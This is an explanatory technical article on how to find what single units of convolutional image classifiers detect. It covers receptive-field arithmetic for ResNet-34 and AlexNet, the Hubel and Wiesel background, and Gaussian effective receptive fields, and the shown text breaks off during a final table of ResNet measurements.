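# Receptive fields and preferred stimuli: finding out what single units of a convolutional network detect

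## Units, receptive fields and preferred stimuli

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mainly on images, that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in the image. Each layer consists of many units. A unit computes a small sum and outputs one number, its activation, which depends only on a bounded region of the image called the unit's receptive field. The unit's preferred stimuli are the image patches that produce the highest activations when they fill its receptive field.

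Engineers choose the layout of such a network, but training determines what its units detect. Training sets the numbers inside the units through small corrections over many labelled images. The resulting network classifies well, but there is no record of what any single unit responds to. One of the simplest ways to find out is to collect the unit's preferred stimuli. To do this, one runs many images through the network, notes which excite the unit most, and crops each of those images to the part that could have affected the unit.

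### What a convolutional layer computes

Take a grey image six pixels wide and six high, dark (0) except for a bright vertical stripe (1) two pixels wide, and a filter, which is a small grid of weights:

$$
x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
w=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, and add up the nine products. The left column of the filter lies on dark pixels and the right column on bright ones, so the sum is 3. One pixel further to the right it is 3 again. After that the filter reaches the far side of the stripe, where the image goes from bright to dark, and the next two sums are −3. Sliding the filter down changes nothing, because all rows of the image are alike, and the result is a 4 × 4 grid in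 which every row is 3, 3, −3, −3. (Signal engineers would call this operation cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the two are interchangeable when the network learns the filter anyway.)

The layer then adds a learned constant, the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero. With a bias of zero, the rows become 3, 3, 0, 0. This filter marks places where the image brightens from left to right. It outputs zero both for a flat grey area and for an edge where the image darkens from left to right, so detecting the second kind of edge requires another filter with the signs reversed.

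The grid of outputs from one filter is a channel, or feature map. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels. It usually receives several as well: a colour image arrives as three (red, green and blue), and a 3 × 3 filter for it has three sheets of nine weights, one sheet per colour, whose sums the layer adds together. In the next layer a filter has one sheet for every channel of the layer before. Leaving out the border of the image, the activation at row $p$ and column $q$ of channel $c$ is

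$$
a_c(p,q)=\max\Big(0,\;b_c+\sum_{m}\sum_{u,v}w_{c,m}(u,v)\,x_m(sp+u,\;sq+v)\Big)
$$

where $m$ runs over the input channels, $u$ and $v$ run over the cells of the filter, and $s$ is the stride, the number of pixels by which the filter moves at each step (1 in the example). The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ do not depend on $p$ or $q$. The same filter applies at every position, and much of what follows rests on that.

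A larger stride thins out the result. With a stride of 2 the filter stops at only two places in each row of the example and gives 3 and −3 before ReLU, which is what one would get by computing all four sums and keeping every other one. Even with a stride of 1 the grid shrinks a little at each layer, because the filter runs out of pixels at the edge. These losses add up: in a case from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 × 5 filters reduce an image of 240 × 240 pixels to 200 × 200, a loss of about 30% of its area, all of it at the borders. The usual remedy is padding, a frame of zeros around the input. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, a stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin derive the output width

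$$
o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1 .
$$

With $i=6$, $k=3$ and a stride of 1, this gives 4 without padding and 6 with one row of zeros on each side.

Many networks also contain pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of a channel. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block. If the 4 × 4 grid above (after ReLU) is split into 2 × 2 blocks, each row of the pooled result is 3, 0. Moving the stripe one pixel to the left changes each row of the grid from 3, 3, 0, 0 to 3, 0, 0, 0, but the pooled rows are still 3, 0. Pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts but loses some precision about where the edge was.

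The pooled value in the top left corner comes from four sums, each over a 3 × 3 window. Together, these windows cover a 4 × 4 block of pixels, and no pixel outside that block can affect the value. Receptive fields grow in this way from layer to layer, and their size depends only on the filter sizes and strides.

### Units, channels and "neurons"

A unit is one value at one position in one channel. The 4 × 4 grid in the example is a single channel with sixteen units, which share a filter but receive input from different parts of the image. Researchers use the word "neuron" for both units and channels, sometimes within one paper. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), whose *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* applies the method to a widely used family of image classifiers, describe a feature map as a lattice of neurons, so a neuron there is a unit. But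 they also use "inactive neurons" for entire channels that output zero for every image in a test set. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) always mean a channel when they refer to the weights of a neuron.

The claim that a neuron "detects cars" covers cars anywhere in the picture if "neuron" means a channel, but only cars in one particular window if it means a unit.

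### Where the two ideas come from

Physiologists studied receptive fields long before convolutional networks existed. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, define the receptive field of a cell in the visual system as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. Stephen Kuffler had already shown that the cells that carry signals out of the retina have receptive fields with a round centre and a surrounding ring, where light on one excites the cell and light on the other inhibits it. In 1958 David Hubel joined Torsten Wiesel in Kuffler's laboratory in Baltimore, and the two planned to extend Kuffler's work to the brain by mapping the fields of cortical cells with small spots of light.

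For about a month Hubel and Wiesel got almost nothing, because the cells did not respond to spots. Hubel (1981) describes the breakthrough in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*. It came during a nine-hour recording from one cell, after several hours had produced only vague responses from one part of the retina. As they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector, "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations. Preferred stimuli of any kind can mislead in the same way, because the part of a stimulus that drives the response may not be the part the experimenter meant to show.

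By 1962 they had a procedure with two steps: find the region, then find the stimulus within it that works best. For 233 of their 303 cells, which they named simple, the first step came close to settling the second. A simple cell's field consists of excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, and from a map of the strips Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict the best stimulus, such as a slit of light that just covers an excitatory strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to weaken the response greatly or abolish it. (They studied 117 of these cells mainly with moving stimuli, and conceded that some of those might have turned out to be less simple on a closer look.)

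For the other 70 cells, the complex ones, spots produced either no usable map or one that predicted nothing. One such cell did not respond to round spots of any size. By trial and error with many shapes, they found that a horizontal slit excited it almost regardless of where in the field the slit lay. To explain complex cells, Hubel supposes that each one collects the outputs of many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. Max pooling does something close to this with the units of one channel. Kobayashi and Shouno trace convolutional and pooling layers back to simple and complex cells through the neocognitron, a network that Kunihiko Fukushima described in 1980.

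### What carries over to a network, and what changes

Locality and the practice of ranking stimuli by the response they produce both carry over to networks, but the working conditions are better. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks, lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can read every unit's activation exactly, without recording noise or tiring cells, for as many images as they like, and recordings over millions of natural images are not unusual. They can also return to the same unit a year later, and colleagues elsewhere can study it too. One can add to Olah's list that the first of Hubel and Wiesel's two steps needs no experiment in a network, because the layout of the layers fixes the largest region of the image that can affect a unit.

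Shared filters help even more. In a brain, a physiologist has to find each cell separately, even when cells at different places have the same preference. In a convolutional network, the units of a channel are translated copies of one another. Olah estimates that in networks for photographs this cuts the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Human primary visual cortex has some 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, have about 1,000 distinct units even on a generous count, few enough for one person to look at them all. Sharing also yields more evidence from each image, since a channel 56 units wide and 56 high applies the same filter to 3,136 overlapping patches. The copies are exact except near the border, where part of a unit's receptive field lies on padding instead of on the image.

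Hubel and Wiesel could tilt or lengthen the slit slightly and see how the cell's response changed, which a fixed collection of photographs does not allow. A search through photographs can find only the best stimulus in the collection. If a unit's ideal stimulus is missing, the search returns the nearest thing to it without any sign that a better one exists.

### Why the filters do not answer the question

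Every weight in a network can be inspected, and for the first layer this makes testing stimuli almost unnecessary. Each first-layer filter has separate weights for red, green and blue, so a program can display it as a small colour picture, and Voss and colleagues note that researchers commonly do so. This picture shows the filter's preferred stimulus, up to brightness and contrast. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that gives the largest weighted sum is proportional to the filter itself.

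If the first layer has 64 channels, a 3 × 3 filter in the second layer has 64 sheets of nine weights each, or 576 weights in all, and there is no natural way to show 64 sheets as one colour picture. A standard factorisation can compress them to three, which can then be displayed in false colour. Voss and colleagues recommend this as a quick check that a filter has learned some spatial structure, but concede that it reveals little about what the weights do in the larger network.

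Interpreting the sheets is harder than dealing with their number. A large weight in the upper left of sheet 17 means that the unit responds more strongly when channel 17 is active in the upper left, but this is uninformative until one knows what channel 17 detects. Voss and colleagues compare the situation to reading a compiled program, in which one first has to work out what each stored value stands for. They give the example of a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Its weights favour windows above wheels, which one can see only after learning which input channels respond to windows and which to wheels. The input channels therefore have to be labelled first, using something other than the weights. Voss and colleagues mostly use synthesised images for this, but patches cut from real photographs can also work.

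Multiplying the weights of successive layers together, back to the pixels, only approximates how the pixels affect a unit. It would be exact if the network computed nothing but weighted sums, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, but ReLU and max pooling are not weighted sums. Voss and colleagues use such products often and find them helpful, but they also show a case in which the product is badly misleading. Some units in InceptionV1 respond to a boundary between fine texture and a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. They take input from earlier units that each respond to one arrangement, such as texture on the left, and are inhibited by texture on the wrong side. When the weights are multiplied through, the excitation from one arrangement cancels the inhibition from the other, so fine texture appears to have hardly any influence on a unit that in fact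 depends on it heavily. This can happen in more places when there are more layers.

For most units in a network, as for the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel studied, no map of the receptive field predicts the best stimulus, so one has to try many stimuli. In the notation of Kobayashi and Shouno, $r_i$ is the receptive field of unit $i$, $x[r_i]$ is the part of image $x$ inside it, and $f_i(x[r_i])$ is the activation that this patch produces. They pass a large set of photographs through a trained network and sort the patches by $f_i$ in descending order. The patches at the top are the unit's preferred stimuli. This method compares many images for one unit, whereas a saliency map colours the pixels of one given image by their influence on an output.

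## Tracing a unit back to a region of the image

To cut the patch $x[r_i]$ out of a photograph, we need to know which rows and columns the receptive field $r_i$ covers. These depend only on the layout of the layers, so an untrained network has the same receptive fields as a trained one.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives formulas for the size and position of the region in networks where each layer feeds only the next. The same rules apply separately to rows and columns, so each layer $l$ can be described by three numbers: the filter width $k_l$, the stride $s_l$, and the number $p_l$ of padding zeros before the first row. Pooling layers also have a width and a stride. ReLU acts on each value separately, so it counts as a filter of width 1 with stride 1.

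### The size of the region

Start at the unit, in layer $L$, and work back towards the image. Let $r_l$ be the number of neighbouring positions in layer $l$ on which the unit depends, so that $r_L=1$. The window of the first of these positions covers $k_l$ positions in layer $l-1$. Each of the other $r_l-1$ windows starts $s_l$ positions further along and pushes the far edge out by that much. Hence

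$$
r_{l-1}=k_l+s_l\,(r_l-1)=s_l\,r_l+(k_l-s_l).
$$

In the form on the right, $s_l r_l$ counts $s_l$ positions for every window, and $k_l-s_l$ corrects for the last window, which is $k_l$ wide. The striped image went through a 3 × 3 convolution and then 2 × 2 pooling with stride 2. The recurrence gives 2 and then 4 for this case, which matches the 4 × 4 block of pixels found by laying out the windows. If a filter is narrower than its stride, the correction is negative and the windows leave gaps. The formula still gives the full width from the first position to the last, including positions in the gaps that have no effect on the unit.

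Subtracting 1 from both sides makes the recurrence easy to solve:

$$
r_{l-1}-1=s_l\,(r_l-1)+(k_l-1).
$$

Since $r_L-1=0$, substituting layer by layer down to the image leaves

$$
r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .
$$

The 1 is the single pixel that would remain if every filter were one pixel wide. Each layer adds $k_l-1$ positions, and the product of the earlier strides converts these into pixels, because neighbouring positions in the layer's input lie that many pixels apart in the image. A layer's stride affects only the terms for later layers, so a large stride in an early layer enlarges the receptive fields of all the layers after it. Padding does not affect the size of the receptive field.

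One can also add up the terms from the image upwards, which gives the receptive field of every layer in one pass, whereas working backwards means starting again for each layer. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, apply both procedures to part of a network for estimating human poses and get 400 pixels each time. They call this region the *effective* receptive field, but Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, use that name for the smaller region that matters in practice.

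A dilated filter has gaps between its weights. If neighbouring weights are $\alpha$ positions apart, one replaces $k$ by $\alpha(k-1)+1$. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, but the scaling constants are fixed in a finished network, so it does not change the receptive field. During training, the constants are computed from all the activations in the layer, so every unit depends on the whole image, as Araujo and colleagues note. Anyone who collects preferred stimuli should therefore run the network in inference mode.

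### ResNet-34, layer by layer

ResNet-34 is the image classifier that Kobayashi and Shouno study, one of a family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and has 33 convolutional layers in a row, followed by a classification layer. It also has shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of two convolutions to the block's output. Leaving those aside for the moment, the sum runs as follows for the early layers:

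| Layer | Filter | Stride | Pixels added | Receptive field | Effective stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 × 7 | 2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3 × 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 4 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 | 35 | 4 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 | 43 | 4 |
| Convolution 6 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 | 51 | 4 |
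| Convolution 7 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 8 | 59 | 4 |

The last column gives the product of all strides so far, which equals the distance in pixels between the receptive fields of adjacent units. Convolutions 2 to 7 make up the first stage of the network and all have a stride of 1, so each adds 8 pixels to the receptive field. Kobayashi and Shouno report patches of 11, 27 and 59 pixels for the pooling layer, layer 3 and layer 7, which match the table.

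### The position of the region

Number the positions in every layer from 0, and let $u_l$ and $v_l$ be the first and last positions in layer $l$ on which the unit depends. The window of position 0 begins $p_l$ places before the start of the layer below, on the padding, and each further position shifts the window by $s_l$:

$$
u_{l-1}=s_l\,u_l-p_l,\qquad v_{l-1}=s_l\,v_l-p_l+k_l-1 .
$$

The extra $k_l-1$ leads from the first cell of the last window to its last cell. Carried down to the image, these rules become

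$$
u_0=S\,u_L-P,\qquad v_0=u_0+r_0-1,
$$

$$
S=\prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i,\qquad P=\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_l\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .
$$

$S$ is the effective stride. $P$ is the effective padding, the distance by which the receptive field of the unit at position 0 extends beyond the edge of the image. It is the sum, over all layers, of each layer's zero padding times the number of image pixels between adjacent positions in that layer's input. With $S$, $P$ and $r_0$ stored for each layer, a program can find the patch for any unit with one multiplication and a few additions.

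The padding of ResNet-34 follows from the sizes of its maps. The architecture table reproduced in *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) gives a width of 112 after the first convolution, and the one in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives 56 after pooling. By Dumoulin and Visin's formula for the output width, a 7 × 7 filter with stride 2 turns 224 into 112 only with three zeros on each side, and 3 × 3 pooling turns 112 into 56 only with one. The later 3 × 3 convolutions keep the width at 56, which also takes one zero on each side. At layer 7 the effective padding is therefore

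$$
P=3\cdot1+1\cdot2+6\cdot(1\cdot4)=29 .
$$

The unit of layer 7 at row 20 and column 30 covers rows $4\cdot20-29=51$ to $51+58=109$ of the image and columns $4\cdot30-29=91$ to $91+58=149$. The preferred stimulus is the square with those bounds, 59 pixels on a side. In a language such as Python, where a range leaves out its end point, the rows are 51:110. The unit one row further down covers rows 55 to 113, so the two patches share 55 of their 59 rows.

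The centre of the region lies at $S\,u_L-P+(r_0-1)/2$. In ResNet-34, every filter has an odd width and a padding of $(k-1)/2$, so the last two terms cancel. The centres then fall on pixels 0, 4, 8 and so on, which is an easy way to check a program. The terms do not cancel in every implementation of a network. For a version of ResNet-50 in the TensorFlow library, Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 483 pixels and an effective padding of 239, where the symmetric rule would give 241, so all its centres lie two pixels further along. A pooling layer that pads only on the far side would account for the difference. It is safer to read the padding from the code that runs.

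### Patches at the border

The layer 7 unit at row 0 covers rows −29 to 29, of which 29 are padding and only 30 belong to the photograph. The receptive field fits inside the image only for units in rows 8 to 48 and columns 8 to 48 of the 56 × 56 map. These make up 1,681 of a channel's 3,136 units, and the receptive fields of the other 46% extend into the padding. Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe the same effect in the last pooling layer of an older network, where a central unit covers nearly the whole image and one near the edge has "a smaller, clipped support".

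A display should keep such a patch at its full 59 × 59 pixels, with the available part of the photograph in its correct position and the rest filled with a plain colour that cannot be mistaken for image content. Sliding the window inwards until it fits would show pixels that cannot affect the unit and would misplace the centre. Enlarging the 30 remaining rows to fill the frame would change the scale, so a thin line in one patch could look like a thick bar in another.

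Even a correctly placed plain area is only a convention. In ResNet-34, only three rows of zeros surround the image itself, and the rest of the effective padding comes from zeros around later maps. A photograph with a grey frame 29 pixels wide would not generally produce the same activation, because the filters would give nonzero responses to the grey and to its edge with the photograph. If border units often appear among a channel's strongest responses, the ranking is worth repeating without them, in case the channel is responding to the border.

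### Published sizes for other networks

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, makes a good test of the size formula because several groups have published the numbers for networks of its type. According to *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), its first filter is 11 pixels wide with stride 4, the second is 5 wide, the remaining three are 3 wide, and pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutions. With 3 × 3 pooling at stride 2, the receptive field grows like this:

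| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Receptive field | Effective stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 |
| Pooling 5 | 3 | 2 | 195 | 32 |

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, give receptive field sizes of 19 and 67 pixels for the first two pooling layers, 99 and 131 for the third and fourth convolutional layers, and 195 for the final pooling layer. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, list sizes and strides for all five convolutional layers and the final pooling layer. Every figure in both papers matches.

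*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) uses image patches 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide for the five convolutional layers of VGG-M, a network of similar depth with a finer first layer. A 7 × 7 filter with stride 2 gives 7, and pooling brings this to 11 with an effective stride of 4. A 5 × 5 filter then adds 4 × 4 = 16, which makes 27. If that second convolution also has stride 2, the next pooling layer brings the size to 43 with an effective stride of 16, and three 3 × 3 filters add 32 each, giving 75, 107 and 139. If the second convolution had stride 1, the third would reach only 51 pixels. A single wrong stride makes all the later patches the wrong size, and comparing a computed size with a published one is an easy way to catch the error.

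### Several paths to one unit

In a residual network, a signal can reach a unit by more than one path. A block computes $y=x+F(x)$, where $F$ is its two convolutions, so each position in the output depends on one position of $x$ through the shortcut and on a 5 × 5 window of $x$ through the convolutions. The formulas apply to each path separately, and the unit's receptive field is the union of the resulting regions.

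Araujo and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the union of two branches' regions changes size from one unit to the next. The outputs of the branches are added. One branch is a single filter of width 5 with stride 2 and two zeros of padding on the left. The other is two filters of width 3, applied one after the other with stride 1 and no padding. Counting from 0, output 1 depends on samples 0 to 4 through the first branch and samples 1 to 5 through the second, for a total of six samples. For output 2, both branches cover samples 2 to 6, for a total of five. The network therefore has no single receptive-field size, and the region for one unit is not a shifted copy of the region for its neighbour.

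The trouble disappears if the paths are aligned, meaning that for every unit all of them are centred on the same pixel. For any two paths $i$ and $j$ this requires

$$
S^{(i)}=S^{(j)},\qquad \frac{r^{(i)}-1}{2}-P^{(i)}=\frac{r^{(j)}-1}{2}-P^{(j)} .
$$

Equal effective strides make the regions from different paths shift by the same amount from one unit to the next, and the other equation makes them start from the same centre. The smaller regions then lie inside the largest, so the path with the largest region determines the size and position of the whole receptive field. Araujo and colleagues require the conditions to hold at every layer. Their software checks them as it works backwards through the network once, keeping the largest path found so far.

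ResNet-34 passes the test. Within a stage, each 3 × 3 convolution extends the region equally on both sides, and the shortcut does not extend it at all. Between stages, the map's height and width halve, and He and colleagues give the shortcut a stride of 2 to match the convolutions. If the shortcut contains a 1 × 1 filter, it reads only one in four positions of the map below, but the 3 × 3 convolution on the main path reads the positions it skips.

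In each of the three blocks up to layer 7, a signal can either pass through the convolutions, which widens its region by 16 pixels, or bypass them through the shortcut. That makes eight paths from the pooling layer to a unit at the end of the stage: one with a region 11 pixels wide, three with 27, three with 43 and one with 59. All are centred on the same pixel. The unit's patch is therefore 59 pixels wide, the same as without shortcuts, but only one path reaches its outermost ring, while all eight cover the central 11 × 11 pixels. This count applies to the activation after the shortcut is added. The output of convolution 7 itself, before the addition, has no 11-pixel path, because every signal there has passed through the last block's convolutions.

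### When the region outgrows the image

Each later stage of ResNet-34 begins with a convolution of stride 2, which doubles the number of pixels that all following layers add:

| End of stage | Convolutional layer | Width of map | Effective stride | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 56 | 4 | 59 |
| 2 | 15 | 28 | 8 | 179 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 | 16 | 547 |
| 4 | 33 | 7 | 32 | 899 |

A unit in the last layer has a receptive field 899 pixels wide, while the image is only 224 pixels wide. The same arithmetic for the shallower ResNet-18 gives 435, the value that Richter and Pal (2022) report in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*. They also cite a figure of 3,079 pixels for EfficientNet-B7, which takes images 600 pixels wide. Some older networks have receptive fields narrower than the image. Araujo and colleagues list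 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, so even at the last convolutional or pooling layer of these networks, a unit's receptive field leaves out part of the image.

In ResNet-34, the receptive field first exceeds the image at layer 17, where it is 227 pixels wide, but patches lose their usefulness gradually. Of the 196 units in a channel of that layer, only the one at row 7 and column 7 covers the entire photograph. The unit in the top left corner covers only about a quarter of it, because most of that unit's receptive field lies on padding. From layer 24 on, where the width reaches 451 pixels, even the corner units cover the whole photograph. Cropping then returns the whole photograph for every unit, so a collection of preferred stimuli no longer shows which object in each photograph the unit responds to.

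There is some evidence that units whose receptive fields cover the whole image do not necessarily use all of it. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) fitted a simple classifier to the activations of each layer to see how far the network had got with its task. In plain networks trained on images of 32 × 32 pixels, the classifier's accuracy stopped improving around the first layer whose inputs already had receptive fields larger than the image. In networks with parallel paths, there was no noticeable change when the largest receptive field exceeded the image size. Accuracy stopped improving only when the smallest one did, and the path with the smallest receptive field also predicted the stopping point in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. This evidence is indirect because the study measured the accuracy of whole layers on small images, not the preferences of single units.

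Richter and Pal therefore find the largest path of little use for judging what a deep layer can extract, and work with the smallest. For ResNet-34, they give the smallest path a receptive field of 139 pixels inside the last block, just before the addition. This is 11 pixels plus the 64 that each of two convolutions adds. After the addition, the smallest path's receptive field is 11 pixels again. The image can't be cropped to this field, because pixels outside it can still change the activation.

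In these layers, the formulas still give the centre of a unit's receptive field. For a last-layer unit at row 3 and column 5, the centre is at row 96 and column 160 of the photograph. That is a reasonable place to start looking, since more paths lead to a unit from the middle of its receptive field than from the edge.

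## Which pixels in the receptive field matter

The pixels in a receptive field influence the unit very unequally, because more paths lead to it from the middle than from the edge, even in a network without shortcuts. With two 3 × 3 convolutions of stride 1, a corner pixel has only one path to the unit, while the central pixel has nine, because it lies in all nine windows that feed the unit. The imbalance grows quickly with depth. Twenty such layers have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, and along a single row the central pixel has 377,379,369 paths to the unit, while the pixel at either end has one.

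### From counting paths to a Gaussian

Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the partial derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{ij}$, the change in the unit's output $y$ per small change in pixel $x_{ij}$. The effective receptive field is the set of pixels where this derivative is not negligible. One backward pass computes the derivative for every pixel. The gradient is set to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at all other units in its layer, then propagated back to the image by back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

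Suppose a network has $n$ convolutional layers with one channel each, stride 1, no ReLU, and $k\times k$ filters whose weights are all 1. Each backward step convolves the gradient map with a $k\times k$ block of ones. This block is the product of a row of ones and a column of ones, so we can treat each dimension separately. After $n$ steps, the gradient at a pixel equals the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. For $k=2$, the path counts along one dimension are the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as $n$ grows.

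For any $k$, dividing the path counts by $k^n$ turns them into probabilities. They describe where a random walk ends after $n$ steps, if each step is equally likely to move it by $0, 1, \dots, k-1$ pixels. The central limit theorem then gives a Gaussian for large $n$. One step has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation is

$$
\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .
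$$

With $n=20$ layers and kernel width $k=3$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{13.3}=3.65$ pixels. A central square that extends two standard deviations to each side is about 15 pixels wide, compared with 41 for the full receptive field. It covers 13% of the receptive field's area and contains roughly 92% of the total gradient. The effective width grows like $\sqrt n$ and the theoretical width like $n$, so the effective share of the width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

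The argument needs some strong assumptions. The weights within a filter can differ, but they must be positive and the same in every layer. Real filters also have negative weights, and at the start of training their weights are random with mean zero, so the expected gradient is zero everywhere. Luo and colleagues therefore apply the argument to the variance of the gradient, which spreads from layer to layer by the same rule. (The typical size of the gradient is the square root of its variance, so its bell is wider by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which gives 5.2 pixels in the example.) To include ReLU, they also assume that activations are symmetric around zero, and that whether a ReLU passes its input is independent of the weights and of the gradient arriving from above. None of these assumptions strictly holds in a trained network. Even where they hold, the central limit theorem applies to cumulative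 totals, so a single pixel can deviate from the curve.

The theory agrees well with measurements in artificial networks with 3 × 3 filters. The maps were Gaussian without ReLU, for both uniform and random weights, and nearly Gaussian with it. Luo and colleagues measured the size of the region as the square root of the number of pixels whose gradient exceeded 4.55% of the central value. On logarithmic axes, this size rose with the number of layers at a slope of 0.56, while the theory predicts 0.5. The ratio of this size to the theoretical width fell at a slope of −0.43, while the theory predicts −0.5. The second slope adds little to the first, because the theoretical width grows almost in proportion to depth, so the ratio's slope should be about 0.56 − 1 = −0.44.

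### Strides, dilation and shortcuts

Luo and colleagues also replaced three of the layers in a network of 15 ordinary convolutions, either with stride-2 convolutions or with dilated convolutions whose weights were spaced 2, 4 and 8 positions apart. Both changes enlarged the effective receptive field considerably, and dilation made it rectangular.

The random walk shows why strides help so much. After a stride of 2, each step of the walk covers two pixels instead of one, which quadruples its variance. Adding up the layers gives

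$$
\sigma^2=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{k_l^2-1}{12}\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i^2 .
$$

For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, with pooling treated as averaging, the formula gives a standard deviation of 26 pixels. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) measured the trained network by averaging gradients over many images. A Gaussian fitted the resulting map with $R^2=0.99$ and standard deviations of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically. The formula is therefore only about 20% too low for a real network, even though it ignores the weights. Two measured standard deviations on each side cover about 130 of the 196 pixels of the theoretical width, or 44% of the area. This is far more than the 13% in the example without strides, because the last three convolutions take such large steps across the image that they contribute nearly three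 quarters of the variance.

If the stride equals the filter width, the windows do not overlap and every pixel has exactly one path. With uniform filters, all pixels then count equally. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with filters of width 2 and stride 2 in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*. When windows partially overlap, pixels can count unequally. For example, a filter of width 3 with stride 2 covers every second pixel twice and the others once. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) trace a checkerboard pattern in the gradient maps of residual networks to this uneven coverage. Because neighbouring pixels can differ sharply in influence for reasons unrelated to the unit's preference, it makes sense to smooth such a map before drawing an outline from it.

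Shortcut connections shrink the effective region because they add paths along which the gradient does not spread. For layer 7 of ResNet-34, whose theoretical field is 59 pixels wide, the formula gives a standard deviation of 8.4 pixels for the convolutions alone. If the shortcut and the convolutions of each block pass on equal shares of the gradient, the standard deviation falls to 6.2 pixels, and four standard deviations span 25 pixels instead of 34. The equal shares are only an illustration, because the actual ratio depends on the weights.

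### What training does to the region

Training enlarged the effective receptive field in both residual networks that Luo and colleagues studied. The first had 17 residual blocks without downsampling and classified the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. The second labelled every part of street scenes from the CamVid dataset and had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to almost 150, but still covered less than a tenth of the theoretical field's area.

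Training also brings filters closer to the uniform ones in the derivation. Tomasini and colleagues decomposed the filters of VGG networks into slowly and rapidly varying patterns. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, slowly varying patterns dominated in every layer except the first. After training on CIFAR-10, they dominated only in layers 2 to 6 of 8. Filters dominated by slowly varying patterns act much like local averages. The data may also shape the region. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) applies the gradient measure to networks that simulate materials and attributes the region's form after training to correlations in the data.

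Kim, Choi and colleagues measured the receptive field of the central unit in the last 7 × 7 map of trained ResNets. They averaged the gradients over channels, set negative values to zero, and then averaged over photographs of birds. The table gives the theoretical sizes of the receptive fields and their fitted standard deviations. The last column, calculated from the fitted curve, shows how much influence remains at the edge of the image, 112 pixels from the centre.

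| Network | Theoretical width | σ, horizontal and vertical | Influence at image edge, relative to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 76.5, 73.7 | 33% |
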